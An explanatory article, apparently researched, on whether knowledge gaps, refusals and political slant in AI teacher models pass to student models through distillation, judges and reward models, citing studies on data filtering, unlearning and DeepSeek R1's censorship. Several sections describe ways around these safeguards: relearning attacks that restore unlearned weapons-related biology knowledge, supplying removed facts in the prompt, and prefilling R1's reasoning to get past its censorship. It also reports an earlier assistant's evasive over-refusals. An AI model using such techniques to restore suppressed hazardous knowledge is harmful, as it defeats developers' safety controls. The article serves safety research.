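# Do deliberate knowledge gaps in AI models pass to the models they train?

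## What is a deliberate knowledge gap, and how could one model pass it to another?

A deliberate knowledge gap is something an AI language model does not know, or does not say, because its developer intended it. Developers create these gaps by filtering the text a model learns from, training it to refuse certain requests, or teaching it a set answer. They also use one language model to train another, by having it write training examples, grade the other model's answers, or supply the reward that training tries to raise. The model whose outputs serve as training data is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. A gap in the teacher could therefore appear in the student, whether or not anyone intended it.

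Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but here it skipped the reasoning and called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". DeepSeek also released six smaller students of R1, trained on about 800,000 samples. The researchers gave these students 10,030 questions that R1 had refused or answered with a stock response, and the students did the same on only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of them.

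So a student that gets such a question will nearly always give some kind of answer. It may have inherited nothing, but a count of refusals and scripted replies would miss a student that answers at length and leans towards Beijing's view, or one that leaves out events it never learned about.

### Missing knowledge, withheld knowledge and slant

Missing knowledge is a gap where the model lacks information because the developer filtered it from the training data or removed it afterwards. The usual reason is safety. OpenAI filtered out certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Anthropic explains that it filtered data this early in its own experiments because it is hard to remove harmful content through unlearning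 (further training meant to erase a body of knowledge) without damaging other abilities.

A knowledge gap can be partial. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, which presumably leaves the model with some knowledge of the subject. It also reports that OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Two models can therefore share a gap because the same filter was applied to both sets of training data, even if neither model passed the gap to the other. Researchers have to rule this out to show that a student model inherited its gap.

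Law can also cause knowledge gaps. The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus leave out websites that have blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. *Apertus* (2025) describes applying these blocks retroactively to every collection of web pages since 2013, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the rule and also removes personal information. The gaps depend on which publishers opted out, since nobody chose a subject to suppress.

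Withheld knowledge is a gap where the model has the information but refuses, evades or recites a set line. R1's answer on Taiwan is an example, as is its refusal to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 evidently had the information, because it fully answered 97.86 percent of the questions it had previously censored when Naseh and colleagues started its reasoning for it with an ordinary opening phrase. A model with missing knowledge needs to be given the information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on text without material related to biological threats, and found that these models could still use such material when it was in the prompt.

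Chinese developers have a regulatory reason to withhold information. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an official Chinese text translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes a bank of test questions for assessing refusals. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. A developer elsewhere might withhold information so that its product does not seem to endorse a party or candidate.

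Slant is a consistent lean towards one view, value or subject in what a model says or rewards, and it need not involve refusing questions. Anthropic deliberately created a slant for safety when it told a model to choose between answers by asking which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Political slant can arise in the same way. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft Chinese standard for labelling training data, the draft's safety aims include censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light. If labellers mark such content as unsafe and a developer trains a model on their labels, the model may develop a political slant.

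Real models can combine these kinds. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data and trained the model to refuse some requests, so it lacks knowledge of some subjects and withholds knowledge of closely related ones. R1's stock answer about Taiwan withholds history and promotes a view in the same paragraph.

### Imitation

The most direct route from one model to another is distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A student can imitate either the teacher's finished text, which is one sort of synthetic data, or the probabilities behind it. For example, if a teacher begins its reply to a question with a refusal seven times in ten, the student can learn that rate from the probabilities but not from a single reply, which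 contains either a refusal or an answer.

Whether a student copies its teacher's text or matches its probabilities seems to matter little for general ability. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter student and a 70-billion-parameter teacher on the same 939,000 pairs of instructions and responses. Over five benchmarks, the student averaged 50.5 when it copied the teacher's text, 51.5 when it matched the teacher's probabilities, and 51.6 when it learned from the dataset with no teacher. Distillation did help when a stronger teacher had training beyond that dataset, raising the average by around 4 points. These averages cover reasoning, science and instruction-following, so a gap on one subject could pass or fail to pass without changing them.

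Safety behaviour transferred differently depending on whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. In off-policy distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each step. If a student starts to comply with a request that its teacher would have refused at once, only the on-policy method supplies the teacher's probabilities at that point. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared the two methods using a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had safety material in its pretraining. The on-policy student came closer to the teacher's resistance to attacks, while off-policy distillation could leave a student less resistant than ordinary safety training did.

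A gap may also change type when it passes from teacher to student. Suppose a teacher knows nothing about a subject and says so. The student's base model (the model it starts from before further training) may have been trained on plenty of text about that subject. If the student copies the teacher's reply, it will withhold knowledge that the teacher lacked. This matters to developers who train models to abstain from questions they cannot answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such training, with example abstentions taken from the model's own attempts because the boundary between known and unknown is specific to each checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training).

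### Judges

A judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. It can influence what a student learns without writing any of the student's training text. In the simplest arrangement, a developer samples several answers from a teacher, has a judge score them, and trains the student only on those that pass. If the judge scores every answer on some subject too low to pass, none of those answers enter the student's training data.

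In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's preferences replace people's. The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which started from the problem of an unintended knowledge gap. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and the team traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

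In their replacement, a model wrote two answers to a prompt. A second model, the judge, received the conversation, both answers labelled A and B, and one principle drawn at random from a list of sixteen (the "constitution"). The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to A and B as the label, rather than just its pick. They collected 182,831 such comparisons about harmlessness, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained another model on the mixture to score answers. Reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant towards answers with high scores.

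The assistant in this set-up receives only a number from the judge for each answer. The judge therefore cannot pass on facts or the reasons for a view, but it can give one kind of answer higher scores than another many thousands of times.

### Reward models

The scoring model in that last step is a reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model. It is trained on comparisons to give each answer a score, which later training is meant to raise. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out two formulas that describe what happens to a preference as it passes through a reward model.

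The first is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It takes each answer to have a hidden score, its reward, and makes the probability of preferring one answer over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Call the answers A and B, their rewards r(A) and r(B), and the probability that the labeller prefers A to B q. Then

q = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Dividing q by 1 − q and taking the natural logarithm, ln, gives the more useful form:

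r(A) − r(B) = ln( q / (1 − q) )

When a labeller has no preference, q = 0.5 and the difference is 0. The difference is 0.41 at q = 0.6 and 2.20 at q = 0.9, and it grows without limit as q nears 1. This helps explain an odd detail in the Constitutional AI work. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistants gave more extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers forced every label into the range from 40 to 60 percent. By the formula, a label of 99 percent gives a reward difference of 4.6, more than ten times the difference for a label of 60 percent.

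The second formula concerns the policy, which is the model being trained to earn a higher reward. If training chased reward alone, the policy could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. Training then tries to maximise the average reward minus b times this divergence, where b is the weight of the penalty. (Rafailov and colleagues write β for b, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes τ.) The policy that does this perfectly has a simple form:

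π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / b ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer to it. π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting policy gives that answer, π(y | x) is its probability after ideal training, and r(x, y) is its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1.

As an example of the two formulas together, suppose a policy at first writes answers favouring side A and side B of some dispute equally often, and a judge prefers side A with probability 0.6. With b = 1, ideal training brings the policy to 60 percent for side A, which matches the judge's preference. With b = 0.5, it brings the policy to 69 percent. Real training does not reach the ideal policy, and developers often rescale rewards, so a value of b in one project means little in another. But a lighter penalty still lets the same preference move the policy further.

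Because the formula multiplies starting probabilities, no reward, however large, can raise a probability of zero. Reward training can make an answer much more or less common, but it can do little if the policy never gives that answer. Reflection AI ran into this limit. Its model rarely abstained at first, so the company fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were abstentions, and only then began to reward abstaining. Similarly, if a policy lacks a body of knowledge, a judge that favours well-informed answers may have none to choose from.

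### Measuring what passed

Comparing a student with its teacher is not enough, because the student may have had the gap before it met the teacher. The transfer ratio corrects for this:

transfer ratio = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a teacher declines 80 out of 100 questions on a sensitive subject, while a student declines 10 before distillation and 45 after. The student's count rose by 35, half the initial difference of 70, so the ratio is 0.5. A student that declined 45 both before and after distillation would have a ratio of 0, even though both students end up declining the same number of questions.

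If the first student had finished at 94, the ratio would be 84/70, or 1.2. This is amplification, meaning that a gap or slant ends up larger in the trained model than in its source. The ratio can also be calculated for a judge, provided the judge and the policy are measured the same way. In the dispute above, the judge favours side A 60 percent of the time, the untrained policy 50 percent, and the policy trained with b = 0.5 69 percent, so the ratio is 19/10, or 1.9.

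The ratio is unreliable when the teacher and the untrained student have gaps of similar size. If the teacher declines 12 questions, the untrained student 10 and the trained student 16, the ratio is 3, although the student's count rose by only six questions. If the untrained student has a larger gap than the teacher, a ratio above 1 means that the trained student ended with a smaller gap than the teacher. It therefore makes sense to give the raw figures alongside the ratio.

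### Several teachers for one student

The examples so far have each had one teacher, one judge or one reward model, but current models often have several of each. Reflection AI's 2026 report describes Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters and freely downloadable weights, which was trained using teachers, judges and reward models.

Reflection trained two teachers from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher specialised in coding, mathematics and long tasks with tools. The alignment teacher specialised in safety, accuracy, following instructions and helpfulness. Early in the alignment teacher's training, a judge filtered candidate answers for its safety examples, removing those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Later, a reward model compared the teacher's answers with fixed reference answers on nine qualities, such as clarity and tone. The reward model was itself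 biased towards long answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length.

The company then merged both teachers into one student by on-policy distillation. The student wrote the answers, and for each answer one teacher supplied its probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The subject of the prompt determined which teacher that was:

| Kind of prompt | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
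| Mathematics, science, code, search | 100% | 0% |
| Following instructions, long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation | 0% | 100% |
| Knowing when to abstain | 0% | 100% |
| Safety | 0% | 100% |

This stage used no other reward, so on safety prompts the student's whole training signal came from a single teacher that Reflection had built partly for the way it refuses. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar setup, in which one student had seven specialist teachers and each prompt went to the specialist for its field. That student received only the teacher's probability for the token the student had written, which is much less information than Beam received.

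The merged student seems to have fully inherited some of the alignment teacher's habits. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which Reflection AI also tracks abstentions and wrong answers, the alignment teacher scored 10.7, the agentic teacher 0.2 and the student 11.3. Refusal behavior transferred less evenly. Reinforcement learning had raised the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent in relative terms and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5 percent. After distillation, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4 percent and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9 percent. Reflection saw the same reversal across its training rounds. These figures can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio, because the student started from its own checkpoint, fine-tuned on examples from both teachers. That starting point may partly explain why the student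 refused less than the alignment teacher.

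## Does a student lack what its teacher does not know?

Whether a student shares its teacher's gaps depends mainly on what the student knows before training. A student that starts with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) knows nothing, so everything it learns comes from its training data. If a teacher that has seen no text about volcanoes writes all of that data, the student will know nothing about volcanoes either. Google trained its smaller Gemma 2 models roughly this way, by distilling during pretraining.

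Most students have already been pretrained when distillation begins. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. If no example concerns volcanoes, forgetting about them doesn't change the error, so training doesn't directly remove that knowledge. Some of it may still fade as the weights change for other reasons, but a pretrained student that learns algebra from the teacher that lacks knowledge of volcanoes will probably still know about them.

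Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested a harder case, in which the training data do touch on the subject, so the student can imitate the teacher's ignorance.

### Two students of one ignorant teacher

The researchers wanted a teacher that truly lacked knowledge of a subject, so they trained one from scratch on data that excluded the subject. They call such a model an oracle. In their language experiment, the oracle had 100 million parameters and learned from a billion tokens of English. A reference model of the same design learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. In the arithmetic experiment, both models had about 300 million parameters. The oracle learned addition and subtraction, and the reference model also learned multiplication and division.

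Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities. One started as a copy of the reference model and the other from random weights. Both were trained on English and Korean text in the language experiment, and on all four kinds of arithmetic in the arithmetic experiment. Because their target was the oracle's probabilities rather than the actual next token, the students learned to predict Korean text as badly as the oracle did. By the end of training, both students' probabilities were almost identical to the oracle's. Judged on these outputs, the pretrained student had a transfer ratio of about 1.

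The team then ran a relearning test, briefly training each model on the removed material to see how fast the knowledge came back. If it returns much faster than in a model that never had it, some of it was probably still in the weights. Each model trained for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens in the Korean test and 2 million in the arithmetic test. The researchers tried ten learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights, and counted the one that worked best for an attacker trying to restore the knowledge.

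The pretrained student quickly recovered Korean, as well as multiplication and division, while the student that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle. So with the same teacher and the same data, the knowledge was missing from the randomly initialized student but closer to withheld in the pretrained one. An auditor could not have told the two students apart by asking ordinary questions, which matters for any audit of a distilled model.

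This result goes further than the volcano example. Training directly encouraged the pretrained student to behave as if it knew no Korean. It learned to do so almost perfectly, but it still kept much of what it needed to relearn the language.

### Teachers made by unlearning

Making an oracle takes a lot of compute, because a developer has to filter the whole pretraining corpus and train a new model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tried teachers that take less compute to make, applying one of three unlearning methods to the reference model. Gradient Difference trains a model to make larger errors on the unwanted text while keeping its errors on other text small. Maximum Entropy trains it to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary when it processes unwanted text, so that its predictions carry no information. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes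 the model's internal activity on unwanted text in a random direction and keeps its activity on other text close to the original.

Maximum Entropy, one of the three unlearning methods, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87 percent to 1.3 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from about 88 to 80 percent. In the relearning test, however, the lost skills came back quickly with all three methods.

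Larger models show the same weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) applied a common unlearning method, NPO, to a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. After unlearning, the model answered 26 percent of questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Three passes of relearning raised its score to 51 percent, and increasing the number of relearning examples to 60 raised it to 63 percent. Sixty examples can hardly teach biosecurity from nothing, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning. Some newer methods resist relearning better, including one described in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) that reduced how much models regained on three test sets.

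Lee and colleagues next distilled each unlearned teacher into a randomly initialized student of the same size, training it for as many steps as the original pretraining. The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The teacher still had the knowledge in its weights, but its outputs no longer showed it, and the student learned only from those outputs. A gap can therefore change type in this direction too, from suppressed knowledge in a teacher to missing knowledge in its student.

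How well this works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with only 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8 percent on those it was meant to lose, both worse than with Maximum Entropy. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but less well than the students of the other two methods. *DUET* (2026) tested an even worse teacher, whose general abilities had collapsed after aggressive unlearning. A student trained to copy this teacher on everything forgot little of the target subject and lost much of its general knowledge. Copying the teacher only on the unwanted subject gave better results, but not as good as those of DUET's own method, in which a prompt guides the teacher.

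### Adding noise instead of starting again

Training every student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues looked for something in between, and their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps. The developer unlearns the subject, damages a copy of the unlearned model, and then repairs the damaged copy by distilling from the undamaged one. The damage follows a simple formula:

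W′ = (1 − α) · W + α · s · N

W stands for the weights of the unlearned model and W′ for the student's starting weights. N is random noise of the kind normally used to start a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace, and s, which Lee and colleagues write as β, sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 the student starts as a copy of its teacher, and with α = 1 and s = 1 it starts from random weights. With α = 0.6 and s = 0.1, a common setting in the experiments, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the usual strength.

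Distillation then ran until the student recovered 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the wanted skills or had gone through the pretraining data once. Larger values of α slowed relearning, but repair took more compute. For Korean, this tradeoff was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, values below about 0.55 had little effect. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could be enough.

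At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

These models are small, and the subjects are convenient. Korean, for example, made up half of the reference model's pretraining data and is easy to separate from English, whereas dangerous biology is a small part of any corpus and shares most of its vocabulary and ideas with ordinary biology. A more realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, and the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. UNDO again slowed relearning in every configuration, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 4.88 percent lower on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to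 relearning and general ability.

The team used α = 0.25 for this experiment because Gemma recovered poorly from more noise. At 0.35, its MMLU accuracy, originally 55 percent, recovered only to 37 percent, and at 0.6 it stayed at 25 percent, which is chance. They attribute this to too little training. They had repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of what Google used to pretrain it, while the small models at α = 0.6 had needed 20 to 35 percent of their pretraining data. This explanation is plausible, but only a developer with far more compute could check it.

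### Gaps made by filtering

Researchers have tested filtering on larger models. In distillation, a filtered model can serve as the teacher or as the base model from which a student starts.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a second version kept flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless. The whole filtering process used less than 1 percent of the training compute.

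On the biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model can score above chance without knowing any biology. When the researchers instead had the models rate each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

The gap in the filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not fill the gap, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. A student built on a filtered base model should therefore keep its gap through a good deal of unrelated training.

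Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter left medical tokens in the text but never trained the model to predict them. Another also never trained the model to predict them, and replaced them with a blank marker.

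One measure of the effect is how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model tested, replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but showed no noticeable loss in most other subjects. In a relearning test, the largest model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU did.

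The effect of the filter's timing supports the argument about starting points. When Rathi and Radford began filtering after 40 percent of training, the filter was about ten times less effective. The model had already learned some medicine by then, and leaving the subject out of the remaining data did not remove that knowledge.

A model with a knowledge gap can give a false answer instead of no answer. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. If this model had been used as a teacher, its student would have been trained on a false claim about botulism. A student that had already learned the correct answer in pretraining would have been trained to contradict what it knew. A gap in a teacher may therefore do more damage when the teacher answers confidently than when it avoids the subject.

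Two recent results suggest that the durability of filtering varies. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same further training, which included viral proteins. The filtered model caught up on other proteins, within the margin of error, but stayed modestly behind on viral ones, by 0.063 on a correlation scale that runs to 1. *DETER* (2026) made a gap in medical knowledge more durable by alternating ordinary pretraining with updates that suppressed learning from some of the removed documents. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach medicine than models that had only been filtered.

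Filtered models can still use facts they never learned if the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A student with a search tool may therefore seem to know a subject entirely missing from its weights.

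### Could an unfiltered teacher restore the knowledge?

A developer may carefully filter a model's pretraining data and then fine-tune the model on synthetic data from a teacher trained on unfiltered data. This could restore the missing knowledge, since a model can learn about a subject from text that another model wrote. It is uncertain how much of that knowledge the student would learn if the developer asked the teacher only for general material, such as summaries and everyday conversations.

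No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, by training a filtered student on an unfiltered teacher's general output and then examining the student on the removed subject. Two findings suggest that the student might learn something about that subject anyway. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from short quotations inside them. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites studies in which students inherited the risk of revealing data that their teachers had memorised.

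The closest thing to a test comes from models trained only on old text, so that they know nothing after a chosen year. One such model, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. Its developers needed modern AI models to turn it into a chatbot. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they say they used one version of Claude as a judge, then fine-tuned Talkie on conversations between Talkie and another version of Claude. They knew this might introduce knowledge from after 1930.

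Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, asked Talkie and similar models about events before and after their cutoffs. The comparison includes their own model, TypewriterLM, which they fine-tuned on answers restricted to words from old source texts, apart from a short list of function words. The figures below count an answer as correct if it added true information about the event, even without the right year:

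| Model | Source of help in fine-tuning | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | None | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, fine-tuned | Modern judge and conversations | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | Answers written freely by a modern model | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, base | None | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned | Answers in the words of old texts | 20.3% | 0.6% |

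After fine-tuning, Talkie recalled about nine of 1,025 later events, up from about three. When the answer also had to include the correct year, it scored 0.0 percent both before and after fine-tuning. The small rise may not have come from Claude. Fine-tuning made Talkie six times better at recalling events before its cutoff, so it probably also made Talkie better at reporting the few modern facts that its pretraining text contained by mistake. TypewriterLM also improved slightly on later events, although it had no modern answers to copy. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes that a library catalogue had dated by the first year of a series.

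So a moderate amount of general help from a modern model seems to bring back very few facts. GPT-1900 is the most direct case, because a modern model wrote its answers outright, but it recalls so little about its own period that a low score on later events is weak evidence. The test also covers only facts, and Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could leak in undetected. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes guarding against leaks by screening every fine-tuning conversation for anything that requires knowledge from 2000 or later.

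The case is different when a teacher writes about the removed subject itself. O'Brien and colleagues unintentionally tested something similar. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biological-threat documents to include errors, then added the results to the final stage of training, hoping this would strengthen their filter. The filtered models' scores on the subject often rose. The researchers suspect that the models had learned enough biological vocabulary to guess better on the test, but had not gained real knowledge. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting.

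The relearning tests suggest that stray mentions of a subject in a teacher's general output are unlikely to fill the gap, since a filtered model can resist relearning a subject from 300 million tokens devoted to it. A teacher asked to cover the subject at length could supply much more than stray mentions. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model may be finding good text, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A knowledgeable teacher could write such text far more cheaply, so a developer who wants the gap to last has to filter the teacher's output as well as web data.

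## Do a teacher's refusals and official lines reach its students?

A student can learn to refuse or repeat an official line from examples, regardless of what it already knows about the subject. Political censorship in Chinese models is the best case to study, because companies have publicly released both censored teachers and students trained on their outputs. The students DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs almost never refuse or recite official lines, but ten censored examples made another student censor most questions about Taiwan.

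### DeepSeek's released students

Naseh and colleagues built their set of 10,030 questions to isolate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They took 96 topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about them. About nine in ten of the questions came from Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They dropped every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on this set is 100 percent by construction. R1 answered with a set line in 97.3 percent of cases and refused outright in the others.

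DeepSeek's six students started from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Each student censored only 15 to 30 questions, mostly about Tiananmen Square, and usually wrote some reasoning before refusing. If the students censored nothing before DeepSeek trained them, the transfer ratio is at most 0.003. Naseh and colleagues think the training data may have accidentally included a few censored samples.

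Some later papers cite this study for the opposite conclusion. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, writes that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it". The results for the released students don't support that. The confusion may come from the study's conclusion that censorship can pass through distillation, "though imperfectly", which refers to a separate experiment where the researchers deliberately added censored examples.

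A rate of 0.15 percent doesn't show that the largest student, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, is free of censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that this student refuses to discuss. They counted a term as refused if the model failed to help with at least three of six requests about it. The refused topics included Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, and protests, none of which the original Llama refused. Their search was designed to find any refusals, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often refusals occur on a fixed list of English questions. A student could therefore refuse certain terms reliably and still score near zero on that list. But the two results differ so much that the difference in method may not fully explain the gap.

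In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that the same student also states falsehoods on these subjects far less often than R1 does. They suggest this may be because the student's Llama base is uncensored.

### Ten examples about Taiwan

To find out how much censored data it takes, Naseh and colleagues trained their own student from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 1,000 distillation examples that other researchers had found effective for teaching reasoning, plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. After five passes through the data, they asked the student 200 other questions about Taiwan.

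With ten censored examples, about 1 percent of the training data, the student censored its answers to 82 percent of the new questions, and with 30 examples, 95.5 percent. Choosing the ten examples to cover different aspects of the subject made little difference (84.5 percent), but replacing R1's answers with one fixed refusal sentence raised the rate to 98.5 percent. Naseh and colleagues suggest that a student memorises a fixed sentence more easily. R1's official lines vary in wording, which may make them slightly harder to pass on than a fixed refusal.

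The censorship also spread beyond Taiwan. The researchers asked 200 questions from ten other political categories, and the student censored more of them as the number of Taiwan examples grew, though the effect was weaker than on Taiwan itself. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the student increasingly answered without reasoning first. R1 skips its reasoning when it censors, so the student had picked up the form of the censored replies and was using it on subjects unrelated to politics, though its answers were not necessarily wrong.

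A developer watching the usual benchmarks would probably have missed this. The student trained with 30 censored examples scored 81.2 percent on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.6 percent for a student trained on the same data without them. It scored 43.4 percent, compared with 41.9, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and solved one more of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

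This was a single student, and it came from a Chinese company, so it may already have had some censorship before it learned from the teacher. That earlier censorship was probably slight, because QwQ-32B, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions.

If ten examples can have this much effect, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained very few censored answers. That would fit Rager and colleagues' description of R1's own fine-tuning tasks as largely logic, reasoning and coding. But this is only an inference, because ten examples among 1,000 may have far more effect than ten among 800,000, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their share of the data.

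### What a censored teacher writes

The number of censored examples in a dataset also depends on the task the developer gives the teacher and the language of the prompt. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate articles deleted from the Chinese internet, they saw no censorship. A developer who uses R1 to summarise news would collect accounts of sensitive events, while one who asks it direct questions about the same events would collect official lines. R1 censored 99.6 percent of the questions when they were translated into Chinese, but 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

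It could also matter whether the student learns from the teacher's reasoning or only from its answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested R1 on 646 Chinese-language prompts about topics censored in China. For 72 of them, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. A student trained on the full text of these responses would see some of the withheld information as well as its omission from the answers, while a student trained only on the answers would see just the evasive replies.

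A dataset without any questions about China can still contain Beijing's positions. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes a test in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in about a quarter. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia but soon moved on to China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership.

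On the ten most affected topics, the four models inserted such material in 24 percent of their English answers and 59 percent of their Mandarin answers. The exact rates are uncertain because Claude scored the answers and the test ran each question only once per language. The models also ran on outside hosting services, which may have added their own instructions. Still, the pattern is a problem for any developer who tries to keep official lines out of a dataset by removing prompts that mention China.

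### A finance student

The San Francisco company CTGT tested the opposite situation, with training data that had nothing to do with politics. In July 2026 it reported using DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's article, explains that DeepSeek wrote only a short hint at the point where the student first went wrong on a problem. The student then continued by itself, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens it wrote. For comparison, CTGT trained another copy of the model with hints that the model had written for itself.

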